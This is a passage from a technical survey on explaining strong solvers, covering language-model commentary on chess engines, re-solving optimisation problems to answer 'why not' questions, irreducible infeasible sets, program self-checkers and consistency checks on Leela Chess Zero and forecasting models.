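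Luck also affects another of Press and Golubev's figures. They took up to three BinProp motifs from each of the eight models and used the test answers to pick the best one for each starting position. The average rose to 0.660, which they take as a sign that better selection could help. But picking the best of 24 coin-flipping motifs in the same way would give about 0.60, so 0.660 is a poor guide to what a selection rule could achieve without the test answers. BinProp still did better than directly prompted motifs, which reached only 0.429 under the same procedure.

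A separate test gives better evidence that the scores measure knowledge of chess. Press and Golubev drew many sets of ten motifs from the four best runs. For each set, they fitted a formula that predicts Stockfish's evaluation by adding up the weights of the motifs that are true of a position. They then used the formula to predict which of two new continuations Stockfish rated higher. Motifs that were merely erratic would not have helped with these predictions, but formulas built from higher-scoring sets matched Stockfish more often, with a correlation of 0.66.

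Fifteen titled chess masters also compared pairs of explanations, one from direct prompting and one from BinProp, without knowing which was which. The table gives their preferences, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Questions | Responses | Preferred BinProp | Preferred the higher-scoring explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 232 | 59.9% (48.5–70.9) | 60.8% (49.8–71.5) |
| At least 75% of masters agreed | 133 | 66.9% (49.6–82.8) | 68.4% (51.4–84.0) |
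| All masters agreed | 71 | 74.6% (48.4–94.7) | 77.5% (52.9–95.2) |

All three intervals for BinProp include 50%, so the masters may have had no real preference for it. When two masters saw the same question, they agreed only 63% of the time. Their choices also measure plausibility more than faithfulness.

### Predicting an evaluation and explaining it

A motif can pass the test on new positions even if Stockfish's evaluation doesn't depend on it. In the bishop example, the advantage might come from another feature that usually accompanies the attack on Black's king. The journalists' model of COMPAS scores had the same weakness. Nearby negatives reduce this risk by keeping most of the board the same, but two plies can still change several things. A more direct test would move the bishop to a square where it no longer attacks near the king, leave everything else in place, and have Stockfish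 evaluate the new position.

Some motifs are also too broad to answer a contrastive question. One of Fable 5's motifs holds if a player's pieces are safe, material is at least level, and the opponent has any of several weaknesses, such as a trapped piece, a weak pawn under attack or a threatened king. This motif may predict evaluations well, but a player who asks why one move is better than another wants to know which weakness it exploits.

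Press and Golubev partly solve this by recording which condition made the function return True. In a game between Carlsen and Erigaisi, for example, one of Opus 5's motifs held because White's bishop attacked g6 and h7 and White's queen attacked f8, all near Black's king, while Black had no such attack on White's king. A program turns these facts into sentences, a language model polishes the sentences, and another program checks whatever claims it can against the board. The reader gets a specific explanation, but the scores in the table measure the whole function and are unaffected by the explanation's wording.

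Press and Golubev provide evidence about behavioural faithfulness in positions with a modest advantage and no immediate tactics. They do not claim to recover the engine's internal reasoning, and their experiment does not indicate whether any part of the neural network Stockfish uses to evaluate positions represents a trapped piece or an attack on the king.

### Putting an engine's plan into words

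Another way to test an explanation is to see whether it helps someone play better. In *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, Cui, Ling and Ng (2026) had language models describe Stockfish's plan for a chess puzzle and then gave the description to a player.

They first built a strategy tree containing Stockfish's best move for each of the player's turns and, for each of the opponent's turns, the three replies Stockfish ranks highest out of the 35 or so that are typically legal. For a three-ply puzzle, this gives seven moves: the first move, three replies, and an answer to each. Every branch answers a counterfactual question, such as what to do if White gives check instead of trading queens. A language model, the describer, then summarized the tree in a few sentences.

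The test tries up to three replies each time the opponent is to move, because a description that covers only the expected reply would look good against an opponent who plays it. The player answers each reply, Stockfish evaluates the results, and the puzzle continues from the reply that the player handled worst. At the end, Cui and colleagues convert Stockfish's evaluation into a probability of winning and use it as the player's score.

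They used two OpenAI models from 2025, o3 and the much weaker chess player gpt-oss-120b, both as describers and as players. The table shows average scores on 100 puzzles. "Concepts" are each puzzle's tags, such as "fork", without any moves.

| What the player received | o3 as player | gpt-oss-120b as player |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.622 | 0.195 |
| The concepts | 0.611 | 0.320 |
| o3's description of the concepts | 0.648 | 0.475 |
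| gpt-oss-120b's description of the concepts | 0.519 | 0.253 |
| o3's description of the tree | 0.813 | 0.580 |
| gpt-oss-120b's description of the tree | 0.795 | 0.619 |
| The tree itself | 0.851 | 0.602 |

Stockfish's own moves would have scored 0.877.

Having the engine's tree made up for almost all of the weaker describer's disadvantage. When the describers had only the concepts, the stronger describer, o3, clearly did better than gpt-oss-120b. Its descriptions scored 0.129 higher with o3 as the player and 0.222 higher with gpt-oss-120b as the player. When both describers had the engine's tree, o3's lead shrank to 0.018 with o3 as the player, and gpt-oss-120b's descriptions scored 0.039 higher with gpt-oss-120b as the player. Scores varied by about 0.04 between runs, so these last two differences mean little.

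This is some of the best evidence that an explainer can use the solver's strength, but the task was easy for a describer. The tree already contained the right moves, so a describer could score well by repeating them without explaining why they were good, even if it got the board wrong. In one puzzle, Black's king has to capture a rook on d6, and both describers recommended the capture but called the rook a knight.

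Cui and colleagues conclude that putting a plan into words is useful but loses information, because players usually did better with the tree itself. For example, o3 scored 0.851 as a player with the tree but 0.813 with its own description. The researchers also had each describer criticize and revise its description over three rounds. With o3's revised descriptions, o3 matched its score with the full tree, and gpt-oss-120b scored 0.654, higher than with the tree.

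With o3 as the player, revision lowered the score for descriptions by gpt-oss-120b, the weaker describer, from 0.795 to 0.678. In the puzzle with the rook on d6, its revised description still recommended the right capture but described the position as lost for Black, while o3's described it as an easy win for Black. The weaker describer could relay the engine's lines fairly well, but its descriptions got worse when it added its own analysis.

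The results with people were less clear. Thirty university students played puzzles from a children's book on chess tactics, with no help, with the book's solutions, or with o3's descriptions. They averaged 0.437 without help, 0.531 with the book and 0.513 with o3's descriptions, where perfect play would have scored 0.722. When the test included only the opponent's best reply, they averaged 0.604 with o3's descriptions and 0.573 with the book. This suggests that the descriptions conveyed the main line well and the alternatives less well, though scores varied so much between students that the differences could be due to chance.

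Press and Golubev ran a version of this method through their own test, using plans written by Fable 5, and it averaged only 2.4%. Their test rewards an explanation for identifying something that remains true in other positions, but a plan names particular moves for one position, and these are of little use in others. The other test rewards an explanation for telling the reader what to play in the position it describes.

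### Giving a commentator the engine's concepts

Earlier work on chess commentary tried to use an engine to analyse the position and a language model only to write the comment. *Improving Chess Commentaries by Combining Language Models with Symbolic Reasoning Engines* (Lee, Wu and colleagues, 2022) trained a language model on about 374,000 comments from an online chess forum, labelled with facts such as the quality of the move and any better move the writer suggested. For a new position, the engine Leela Chess Zero supplied these labels, which relieved the language model of "any reasoning tasks".

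Crowdworkers preferred the commentary to that of a 2018 system in at least 72% of cases. They preferred it to that of a similar model that saw the board but not the labels in only 54% to 59% of cases. The labels mark a move as a mistake and show what would have been better, without giving the reason.

In *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models* (2024), Kim, Goh and colleagues tried to supply the reason for a move as well. They took concepts such as king safety and passed pawns from an old version of Stockfish that computes a score for each. For every concept, they collected positions with very high and very low scores and trained a simple classifier to distinguish the two groups using the activity inside Leela's neural network. The classifiers were right 91% of the time on average. To explain a move, they compared each concept's score before and after the move and told GPT-4o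 which concepts had changed most.

Five experienced players rated comments on 50 moves. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4o's comments averaged 0.36 for correctness when it had no help, 0.43 when it was given the engine's evaluation, and 0.60 when it was also given the concepts. Comments by human forum users averaged 0.62. Adding the concepts also raised the completeness score of GPT-4o's comments from 0.49 to 0.59.

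The improvement was mostly in simple errors. The share of comments that mentioned illegal moves or missing pieces fell from 46% for GPT-4o alone to 20% with the evaluation and concepts. The share that misjudged a long-term advantage was 28% in both cases, and the share that wrongly evaluated the move or position barely changed, from 32% to 34%. Kim and colleagues also gave the model a list of attacks on the board to keep it from inventing pieces, so the concepts may not account for all of the drop in simple errors.

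Their explainer uses the solver's internals, but the experiment does not show that it needs to. The old version of Stockfish can compute the same concepts directly from the board, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that its scores would be more accurate. They used Leela's internals partly because the network might contain knowledge that no human formula captures. Finding a concept in the network also does not prove that Leela used it to choose the move, because a classifier can detect information that the rest of the network does not use.

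In Press and Golubev's test, commentary that Fable 5 wrote with these concepts scored 0.051, compared with 0.031 for direct prompting and 0.296 for BinProp. Fable 5 had to translate the commentary into Python for this test, and any comment without a usable translation scored zero. The low score may be partly due to information lost in translation.

### Fluent commentary with false claims

A language model can misdescribe accurate engine output. Hebbar and colleagues measured how often this happens by breaking commentary into small claims and checking each one with chess software. For example, a model might write that a queen on e4 stands in the centre, attacks the bishop on b4 and can invade along the e-file. The check would show that the first claim is true, but that the queen does not attack b4 and a pawn blocks the file.

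Six models were tested on moves from 325 chess positions. Without chess tools, 22.0% of GPT-5.4's checkable claims were false. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 10.8% wrong, and the worst, a small Qwen model, got 55.5% wrong. Letting GPT-5.4 consult Stockfish and look up piece positions and legal moves reduced its error rate to 9.2%. The tools also raised its score for recognizing bad moves from 12.5 to 97.6 out of 100. This score combines how many mistakes it caught with how often its criticism was justified.

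Tools helped less with finding the important ideas. Hebbar and colleagues compared the commentary with points that strong human annotators made about 125 of the positions. GPT-5.4 covered 44.6% of those points without tools and 44.0% with them. DeepSeek V4 Pro improved from 30.1% to 57.2% with tools, but no model covered more than 60.9%. Hebbar and colleagues argue that a model still needs to understand chess to choose which facts matter and combine them into an explanation.

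This measure is limited for superhuman moves because it credits a model for repeating what human experts noticed but not for sound ideas they missed. A low score shows that the commentary leaves out recognized ideas, but a perfect score would not show that it captures what makes the engine stronger than those experts.

Fluency is a poor guide to whether a comment is accurate. In one example, an older method that uses a language model as the judge gave a comment 4.9 out of 5, although two of the comment's three main claims were false. Hebbar and colleagues also use a language model as the judge, but require it to check claims with chess software. This judge agreed with human experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another. A judge that plays chess poorly can therefore catch many false claims about the board if it has suitable chess software.

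### Does a stronger player explain better?

None of these studies plots the quality of explanations against the explainer's playing strength. Press and Golubev compare eight models but do not report how well they play. Cui and colleagues compare only two describers. Kim and colleagues measured how often four language models could find a checkmate in one move (1% to 56%), but used only GPT-4o for the commentary that people rated. Hebbar and colleagues link false commentary to weak play but do not measure both in the same models.

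In the indirect evidence, the stronger describer's advantage depended on how much the engine provided. The advantage was large when the describer had to find the moves itself and almost disappeared when it received the engine's lines, but it returned when the describers revised their own work. Even models with full access to Stockfish had difficulty choosing the important ideas. Playing strength may therefore matter more for deciding what is worth reporting than for reporting what an engine would do.

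A study's definition of a good explanation can also favor stronger explainers. Bhaskar and colleagues, for example, count recommending a near-optimal move as part of explanation quality, so stronger players will tend to score higher by definition. But when the task is to explain why an engine chose a particular move, the explainer's own choice of move is irrelevant because the engine has already chosen.

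A cleaner experiment would train copies of one language model to different playing strengths, give them all the same engine answers, and test their explanations on unseen positions. Chess training would probably also teach the stronger copies more concepts, so in one condition every copy should receive the same list of motifs. If the stronger copies still gave better explanations even with that list, skill at chess would be helping in some way other than supplying vocabulary.

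## Explaining optimisation and planning programs by re-solving altered problems

Programs that choose suppliers, schedule staff or plan deliveries are easier to question than chess engines because somebody has already written down the whole problem: the decisions to make, the constraints they must satisfy, and an objective such as minimising total cost. An exact solver finds decisions that satisfy every constraint and proves that no other such decisions would meet the objective better. To answer "Why not do this instead?", an explainer adds a constraint that forces the alternative, runs the solver again and compares the two results.

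Suppose a buyer needs 100 units of a part. Supplier A charges 5 per unit and can provide at most 60. Supplier B charges 6 per unit and can provide any quantity. Supplier C charges 4 per unit plus a fixed fee of 300. The solver's plan is to buy 60 units from A and 40 from B, for a total of 540. The buyer notices that C has the lowest unit price and asks, "Why not use C?"

The explainer adds the constraint "order from C" and reruns the solver, which now buys all 100 units from C for 700. Using C would therefore cost 160 more. The explainer can see why by comparing the two bills. The units cost 140 less (400 instead of 540), but C charges a fee of 300. C would break even if its fee fell to 140. To check this, the explainer can remove the added constraint, set the fee to 139 and rerun the solver, which then switches to C for a total of 539.

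The explainer only had to write one constraint and do some subtraction, without optimising anything. An explainer that worked out the alternative itself might have kept A's 60 units and moved only B's 40 to C, for 760. It would have missed that A is no longer worth using once the buyer has paid C's fee, and so would have overstated the cost of using C.

In general, let z* be the lowest cost of the original problem and z_Q the lowest cost once the solver must also satisfy the constraint Q from the user's question. An extra constraint can only remove options, so

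z_Q ≥ z*,

and the difference z_Q − z* is the exact price of the alternative. If the difference is zero, the alternative is just as good as the original answer. If no set of decisions satisfies all the constraints, the problem is "infeasible", which means the alternative is impossible under the stated rules.

The inequality can fail if the solver isn't exact. Many solvers stop at a time limit and return the best answer found so far. If the forced alternative then has a better objective value than the original answer, the original wasn't the best one, and the explainer has detected this mistake even though it could not have found either answer itself.

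Benjamin Krarup and his co-authors, who ran the 2021 study of people's questions about plans, use this method for automated planning. A planner chooses a sequence of actions, and the user's question is turned into a constraint on those actions. "Why does the robot visit the storeroom?" becomes a ban on visiting the storeroom, and "Why doesn't it recharge first?" becomes a requirement to recharge first. The planner then produces a new plan for the user to compare with the old one. Planners often return a workable plan without proving that it is the best, so the user's suggestion sometimes leads to a better one.

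### Turning a question into a constraint

OptiGuide, a system from 2023, uses GPT-4 to translate the user's question into mathematics. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (Simchi-Levi, Mellou and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft uses such a system in the supply chain for its cloud data centres. An optimiser decides which servers to ship where and when, and employees called planners check the result. The planners know the business but are not necessarily experts in optimisation, so they used to take their questions to engineers, which could cause days of delay.

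A planner can now ask what it would cost to install some servers a week earlier. GPT-4 writes a small change to the mathematical model, the optimiser solves the changed version, and GPT-4 puts the result into words. The new plan is used only for comparison with the existing one. GPT-4 doesn't need access to the company's data, because the code it writes runs on Microsoft's systems.

Simchi-Levi and colleagues report an accuracy of around 90%, and *ORPilot* (Xie, 2026) gives over 90% for OptiGuide at Microsoft. The deployed system handles only the most common what-if questions, so its accuracy would probably be lower on the full range of questions a planner might ask.

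Chen, Constante-Flores and colleagues (2025), in *OptiChat*, tested a similar system on 24 optimisation problems from areas such as manufacturing, transport and energy. The problems averaged about 1,000 decision variables and 320 constraints. Twenty-nine people with experience in optimisation wrote 172 questions of five kinds. The table illustrates each kind with a question about the supplier problem and gives the accuracy of four OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025.

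| Kind of question | Example | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | o3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retrieval | How much do we buy from B? | 66.7% | 92.3% | 94.9% | 97.4% |
| Sensitivity | How does the cost respond to A's limit? | 72.2% | 94.4% | 94.4% | 94.4% |
| What-if | What if C's fee falls to 100? | 64.1% | 94.9% | 84.6% | 87.2% |
| Diagnosing | No plan works. What is the smallest fix? | 53.8% | 84.6% | 89.7% | 89.7% |
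| Why-not | Why not use C? | 62.2% | 54.1% | 62.2% | 78.4% |

For the first four kinds, the language model chooses a ready-made function and fills in the details. The diagnosing function, for example, lets the user name the limits that could change in practice and finds the smallest total change that makes the problem solvable. If B and C both closed, it would report that A has to supply 40 more units. In a why-not question, the user can propose any alternative, so no fixed function covers these questions and the language model has to write the constraint as code.

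The ready-made functions made the biggest difference on questions where the method requires expertise. Without them, both GPT-4.1 and o3 fell from 94.4% to zero on sensitivity questions, and on diagnosing questions GPT-4.1 fell from 89.7% to zero and o3 to 33.3%. But o3 did slightly better on what-if questions without them. A weak explainer can therefore rely on functions experts wrote in advance for some of its ability to ask questions, as well as relying on the solver to solve the problems.

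The why-not scores come from only 37 questions, and o3 answered just six more correctly than GPT-4.1. Newer models would probably do better. The kinds of mistake the models made are more informative than their scores.

### Answering a different question

Chen and colleagues sorted the failures of GPT-4.1 and o3 into three types. Syntax errors are invalid function calls or code that doesn't run. Classification errors occur when the model mistakes one kind of question for another, such as a why-not question for a what-if. Logic errors occur when everything runs but the constraint, or the part of the problem the model selects, isn't what the user meant. Syntax errors made up 46.8% of GPT-4.1's failures but only 10% of o3's, while logic errors made up 21.9% of GPT-4.1's failures and 65% of o3's.

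Although o3 failed less often overall, these shares imply that it made about twice as many logic errors as GPT-4.1. Some of GPT-4.1's attempts may have crashed before they could produce a wrong answer. The extra logic errors are worrying because they are harder for users to notice than crashes. The program still returns an exact, credible answer, but to a different question from the one the user asked.

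In the supplier problem, "Why not C instead of B?" could mean two things. The buyer may want to order from C and buy nothing from B, which costs 700 because the solver also drops A. Or the buyer may want to keep A's order and give B's share to C, which costs 760. Both costs are exact, but each applies to only one interpretation of the question.

An explainer can also get the constraint backwards. If it added "order nothing from C", the solver would return the original 540, and the explainer might report that using C costs nothing extra. One of the two worked examples in OptiChat's instructions to the language model appears to contain this mistake. The example's question is why the best plan doesn't have production costs larger than transport costs, but the sample code requires production costs to be no larger than transport costs, a constraint the best plan already satisfies.

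A constraint that represents an alternative has to rule out the original answer, so if the original answer satisfies it, the explainer has mistranslated the question. A program can check this without solving anything, but the check wouldn't distinguish between the two readings of "instead of B", since both rule out the original order. For that, the explainer would have to put its constraint into plain words and ask the buyer to confirm it.

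A wrong translation can still produce the right final cost. For example, "buy nothing from A or B" and "order from C" both cost 700. Chen and colleagues graded why-not answers by comparing costs, then checked the constraints in the passing answers by hand, because a wrong constraint occasionally produces a matching cost.

The explainer can also misreport the result of a correct query. OptiChat's sample code limits the solver to five minutes. If the solver doesn't finish with a proven optimum, the code prints that the problem is "infeasible or unbounded", even if the solver ran out of time. An alternative that is only hard to evaluate could then look impossible. The code also prints the solver's reason for stopping, so a language model that checks it could avoid this mistake.

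### From a price to a reason

Knowing how much worse an alternative is may not tell the user why it is worse. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2025) criticise OptiGuide on this point in *Decision Information Meets Large Language Models*, arguing that such explanations often just summarise the new result. Their system, Explainable Operations Research, divides the work among three language-model agents. One handles the conversation with the user, another changes the code and writes the explanation, and the third checks the code before it runs. The system can add, delete and combine constraints, and it explains both the change to the code and the change in the result.

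It also measures how much a question alters the problem. A program represents the problem as a network that links each decision to the constraints it appears in, then counts the edits needed to turn the old network into the new one. Zhang and colleagues treat a large count as a sign that the change substantially affects the decision. But the count doesn't measure how much the answer changes. Cutting C's fee from 300 to 139 is one edit and moves the entire order to C, while raising C's fee to 400 and its unit price to 5 takes two edits and leaves the order unchanged.

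OptiChat showed a related weakness when explaining a supply chain that required two expensive recovery centres, which handle returned goods. A user asked why one wouldn't be enough. The solver found that no plan could work with fewer than two, and the language model added that a single centre "might not have sufficient capacity". This reason was plausible, but it was a guess, because the re-solve had not identified which constraint was responsible.

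The missing information is an irreducible infeasible set, or IIS. This is a set of constraints that cannot all hold at once, although removing any one of them would make the rest possible. To explain why the solver didn't use C, an explainer can put four demands to it:

- buy 100 units;
- buy at most 60 from A;
- order from C;
- spend no more than 540.

The four demands cannot all be met together. The explainer drops each in turn and restores it only if the others can be met without it. Dropping A's limit doesn't help, because C has the lowest unit price and 100 units from C already cost 700 with the fee, so the explainer leaves that limit out. Dropping any of the other three demands lets the rest be met, so those three form the IIS. C is rejected because its fee makes it too expensive for an order of 100 units, and A's limit is irrelevant.

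The limit does matter if the buyer asks, "Why buy anything from B?" A ban on B then replaces the order from C, and removing the limit would let A supply all 100 units for 500. All four demands are now in the IIS.

This is the same trimming procedure that Angluin used to find certificates. Its main assumption, monotonicity, always holds for infeasibility because removing a constraint can never make a solvable problem unsolvable.

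### Explaining a large conflict

Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2026) build explanations this way in *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces*. They add the user's alternative to the problem and require the result to be at least as good as the original optimum. If a solution exists, the alternative is equally good. Otherwise, the solver returns an IIS, a minimal set of conflicting constraints. If the IIS includes the requirement to match the optimum, the alternative is allowed but worse, and if it doesn't, the alternative breaks the problem's rules even if a worse result is acceptable.

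One of their examples is a degree planner that recommends courses over six semesters, starting in autumn. It puts Programming Fundamentals in semester 2, and a student asks why it isn't in semester 4. Programming Fundamentals is a prerequisite for two courses that run only in spring, and the student needs one of those two before a compulsory operating systems course that runs only in autumn. If the student took Programming Fundamentals in semester 4, they couldn't take either spring course until semester 6, which would leave no autumn semester for operating systems. The IIS contains eight constraints besides the student's request.

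A list of eight constraints doesn't show how they fit together, so Lera-Leri and colleagues turn it into a "graph of reasons". Each constraint becomes a sentence based on an expert's template, and a link joins any two constraints that involve the same decision. GPT-4o writes the explanation from the sentences and links. For comparison, it also wrote explanations from the sentences alone.

For semester 4, GPT-4o mentioned all eight reasons when it had the graph but only three when it had the list. With the list, it left out that the operating systems course is compulsory and runs only in autumn, and it wrote that moving Programming Fundamentals to "a later semester" would delay the courses that depend on it. A student would probably conclude from this that semester 3 was impossible too, but semester 3 is just as good as semester 2.

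The same pattern appeared in 65 pairs of explanations for degree plans and 65 for project schedules. GPT-4o mentioned 84% of the relevant reasons for degree plans with the graph and 64% without it. For project schedules, the figures were 85% and 69%. The graph made little difference when there were fewer than five reasons, since GPT-4o could already handle those. With the graph, it mentioned about 30% more of the reasons when there were five to ten, and about 20% more when there were more than ten.

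GPT-4o therefore had trouble explaining large conflicts even after the solver had found them. It didn't need to be good at planning degrees to explain a degree plan, but it did need to connect a chain of constraints, and giving it a graph of those connections helped. The scores measure how many reasons an explanation mentions, not whether it describes them correctly. A standard readability formula estimates that a reader would need nearly 21 years of formal education to follow the degree-plan explanations, with or without the graph, although they are meant for people starting a bachelor's degree.

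When GPT-4o had only the course data and the recommended plan, it invented a prerequisite conflict to answer why Programming Fundamentals wasn't in semester 3. It had accepted the assumption in the question that semester 3 must be worse. The solver finds no conflict in this case, so an explainer that runs the query has no reason to invent one.

An IIS can also be a true but incomplete answer. Suppose the company has a rule against ordering from C because of past late deliveries. C's fee and the rule are two separate obstacles, but the solver may return a conflict involving only the fee. A buyer who negotiated the fee down to 100 would find that C was still unavailable. This is the overdetermination problem again, and the buyer can address it by removing the first obstacle and asking again. A large problem can have an enormous number of IISs, and Lera-Leri and colleagues use whichever one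 the solver finds, which is usually but not always the smallest.

Finding a conflict was often much faster than solving the original problem. For project schedules, the median times were 3.3 and 31.2 seconds respectively. But this method doesn't show how much worse an alternative is, so a user who wants to know that still needs to re-solve the problem.

### Declining to give a number

Solvers often report a shadow price for each constraint, which is how much the optimum would change if the limit moved by one unit. If A could supply 61 units, the buyer would save 1, because a unit from A would replace a more expensive one from B. Each extra unit saves the same amount until A supplies all 100.

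Shadow prices have a clear mathematical meaning when every decision can vary continuously. Problems with yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to pay C's fee, don't have shadow prices in this sense. Fellahi (2026), in *pyoptexplain*, asked six optimisation tools for a shadow price in such a problem. Five returned an error or no value, but the solver HiGHS returned 0.0. In the supplier problem, a reader could take this to mean extra capacity at A is worthless, although one more unit would save 1.

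Fellahi's tool, pyoptexplain, reports a quantity only if the quantity makes sense for the problem's structure and the chosen solver can compute it reliably. Otherwise the tool reports the quantity as unavailable and doesn't estimate it. It also withholds a single shadow price for a constraint if the software has split that constraint into several and the combined price could be ambiguous. These safeguards can fail because users can declare a problem's structure themselves, and the tool doesn't check whether they are right.

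When no shadow price exists, re-solving can still show how a limit affects the cost. In one of Fellahi's examples, five tasks have to be assigned to three production lines, and the cheapest assignment costs 43. Line A uses only 3 of its 6 units of capacity, yet raising its capacity to 7 lowers the cost to 41, because a task that would be cheaper on line A needs 4 units and only 3 are free. Changing each limit and rerunning the solver would reveal this effect, which an explainer would miss if it looked only for constraints with no room to spare.

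Even a valid shadow price can depend on which solver produced it. Fellahi ran HiGHS, Gurobi and CPLEX on a standard test problem with 27 constraints and 32 variables. All three found the same optimum, but HiGHS and Gurobi gave one constraint a shadow price of about −2.27, while CPLEX gave it zero. All three were correct, because several sets of prices were consistent with the optimum and each solver reported the set it reached. The tool still reports such prices, but it runs the same problem on several solvers, which makes the disagreement easy to see. Changing the constraint's limit by a stated amount and re-solving avoids the ambiguity, because every exact solver must then return the same optimal value.

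Fellahi designed these tests for the tool. They show that solvers can return misleading numbers, but not how often users see such numbers or are misled by them.

### Faithful to the problem as written

When the translation is right and the solver is exact, an explanation from re-solving is behaviourally faithful, but it doesn't show how the solver found its answer. Solvers for problems with yes-or-no decisions usually split the possibilities into groups and discard any group that cannot contain a better answer than the best found so far. Re-solving doesn't reveal which groups the solver examined or in what order.

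The solver's search does matter when two answers tie. Semesters 2 and 3 were equally good for Programming Fundamentals, so the stated problem doesn't explain why the planner chose semester 2. Only an account of the search could explain that, but it is more useful to tell the student that semester 3 would be fine too.

There is much less evidence that these explanations help people than that they are accurate. Krarup and co-authors found that people ask contrastive questions, which shows a demand for such answers but not that the answers improve decisions. Fellahi cites interviews with fifteen developers of optimisation software, who trusted solvers but saw them as a "magical box". Chen and colleagues measured whether OptiChat's answers were correct, but not whether its intended users made better decisions with them. Lera-Leri and colleagues plan to ask students whether the explanations of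 their degree plans are useful, but have not yet done so.

Re-solving also assumes that the problem is stated correctly. If C has waived its fee but the old figure of 300 is still in the data, the advice will be wrong even though every step of the explanation is correct. Such errors could become more common as language models start to write the optimisation problems too. On a benchmark of industrial problems described in words, Xie's system built a correct model 46% of the time with GPT-4o and 75% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Those descriptions were meant to be complete, whereas business users often leave out assumptions that seem obvious to them. Xie warns that these omissions produce models that are "technically correct but practically wrong". To reduce the risk, the system asks the user questions, one at a time, before it writes any mathematics.

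Adding a constraint and re-solving can't detect a wrong fee, because the original and altered problems both contain it. The explanation may still help a person find it. A buyer who sees only "60 from A and 40 from B, for 540" has no reason to think about C's fee, but may remember that C no longer charges it after reading that C was rejected because of a fee of 300.

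## Stress tests that expose a strong solver's errors

An explanation of a solver implies predictions about altered inputs, and a single wrong prediction counts against it. An explainer may lack the concepts needed to produce a good explanation but still be able to refute a bad one, using a change whose effect is easy to work out. For example, if someone claims that a chess engine's score measures which side is winning, a beginner can swap the colours, turn the board around and ask for the score again. The beginner may not know who is winning, but knows that the score should be the same.

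### Checking a program against itself

Program checking provides the clearest cases. Suppose a program P should multiply any whole number from 0 to 100 by 7 and return the remainder after division by 101. It is right except on 20, where it returns 40 instead of 39. A checker that can add and subtract but not multiply can still find the mistake. The correct function f is linear, which means that f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r), with totals above 100 starting again from 0 like hours on a clock. Therefore

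f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r).

The checker picks r at random, say 50, and queries P on 70 and 50. P returns 86 and 47, which differ by 39. This conflicts with the 40 that P returned for 20, so at least one of the three answers is wrong.

Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld showed how to use such comparisons to correct a program as well as test it (summarized in Warmbrand, 2003, *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*). Because r is random, r and x + r are each equally likely to be any number in the range. If P errs on 1% of inputs, it has a 1% chance of erring on each, so the difference P(x + r) − P(r) is right at least 98% of the time. This holds even for an x that P always gets wrong. If the checker tries five values of r and takes the most common result, it will be wrong less than once in 10,000 attempts.

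Passing the test proves less than failing it, because a program that multiplied by 8 instead of 7 would also be linear and would pass every comparison. To rule out that program, the checker needs another fact, such as f(1) = 7. The checker also needs to compare at least three answers at a time because, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, some functions on strings of bits are far from linear even though any two of their answers fit some linear function.

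Warmbrand presents the method as working for any function, but it only works if the answer for x can be calculated from the answers to random inputs. This is possible for multiplying numbers and matrices. Nobody knows a formula that calculates the value of a chess position from the values of other, random positions.

*GI (complexity)* describes a different kind of checker, by Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan, for programs that decide whether two networks are identical apart from the names of their points. If the program answers "yes", the checker uses it to match up the points one at a time and then compares the links itself. If the program answers "no", the checker secretly picks one of the networks, shuffles its names, and asks whether the result is identical to the first network. If the "no" was wrong, the shuffled copy could have come from either network, so the program can only guess and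 has about one chance in a million of passing 20 rounds. The checker can test the answer without learning how the program compares networks.

Nobody knows whether every hard problem has a checker. Suppose a program decides whether a fleet of vans can finish its deliveries by noon. A checker can test a "yes" by using the program to build a schedule and then verifying that schedule. Nobody knows a comparable test for a "no", for this or any other NP-complete problem. An explainer that tells a buyer or a student that an alternative is impossible may therefore have to trust the solver on that point.

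### Contradictions in superhuman answers

A correct evaluation of a chess position must obey some simple rules. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tested the engine Leela Chess Zero on four of them. Its score runs from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. If the player has only one legal move, the score should be the same before and after it. The score should also stay about the same after the engine's own recommended move. Swapping the two sides shouldn't change the score, and neither should rotating or reflecting a board without pawns or castling.

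| Change | Positions | Scores differ by more than 0.1 | Scores differ by more than 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rotate or reflect the board | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Play the recommended move | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two sides | 400,000 | 0.07% | under 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare, but some were extreme. In one position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it put Black's chance at 0%, because White could now force checkmate. Fluri and colleagues also found contradictions in Stockfish.

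When Leela examined eight times as many positions before each evaluation, the number of failures fell, but only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. Fluri and colleagues also tried a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly modifies the boards that produce the largest contradictions. This method chooses its queries more purposefully than random testing does, but requires no more skill at chess. In a version of Leela that searched more deeply, random testing found differences above 0.5 on 0.05% of boards without pawns, while three runs of the algorithm found them on 0.2% to 0.5%.

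A contradiction between scores proves that at least one of them is wrong, but not which one. It can also show that an explanation of the engine's score is incomplete, even if the chess reasoning in it is sound. Suppose an engine favours White in a position where White's bishop attacks squares near Black's king, but scores the position as level when the two sides are swapped. The bishop's attack may still be a good reason to prefer White's side, but it cannot fully explain the engine's score, because the swapped position contains the same attack.

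An engine that scored every position as a draw would pass all four checks, so consistency is a weak sign of accuracy. A single contradiction disproves the claim that the score is always right, but hundreds of thousands of passes cannot prove it. As the query bounds showed, a rare exception can be very hard to find.

### Forecasts and legal judgments

Fluri and colleagues applied the same approach to questions whose answers nobody knows yet. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to forecast events, then checked whether the forecasts were consistent with each other. They scored each inconsistency from 0 to 1 and called it strong if the score exceeded 0.2.

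| Rule | Sets of questions | GPT-3.5, strong violations | GPT-4, strong violations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The chances that an event will and won't happen add up to 1 | 175 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the forecast | 104 | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities that can only rise or only fall do so, such as the 100-metre record | 50 | 42.0% | 16.0% |
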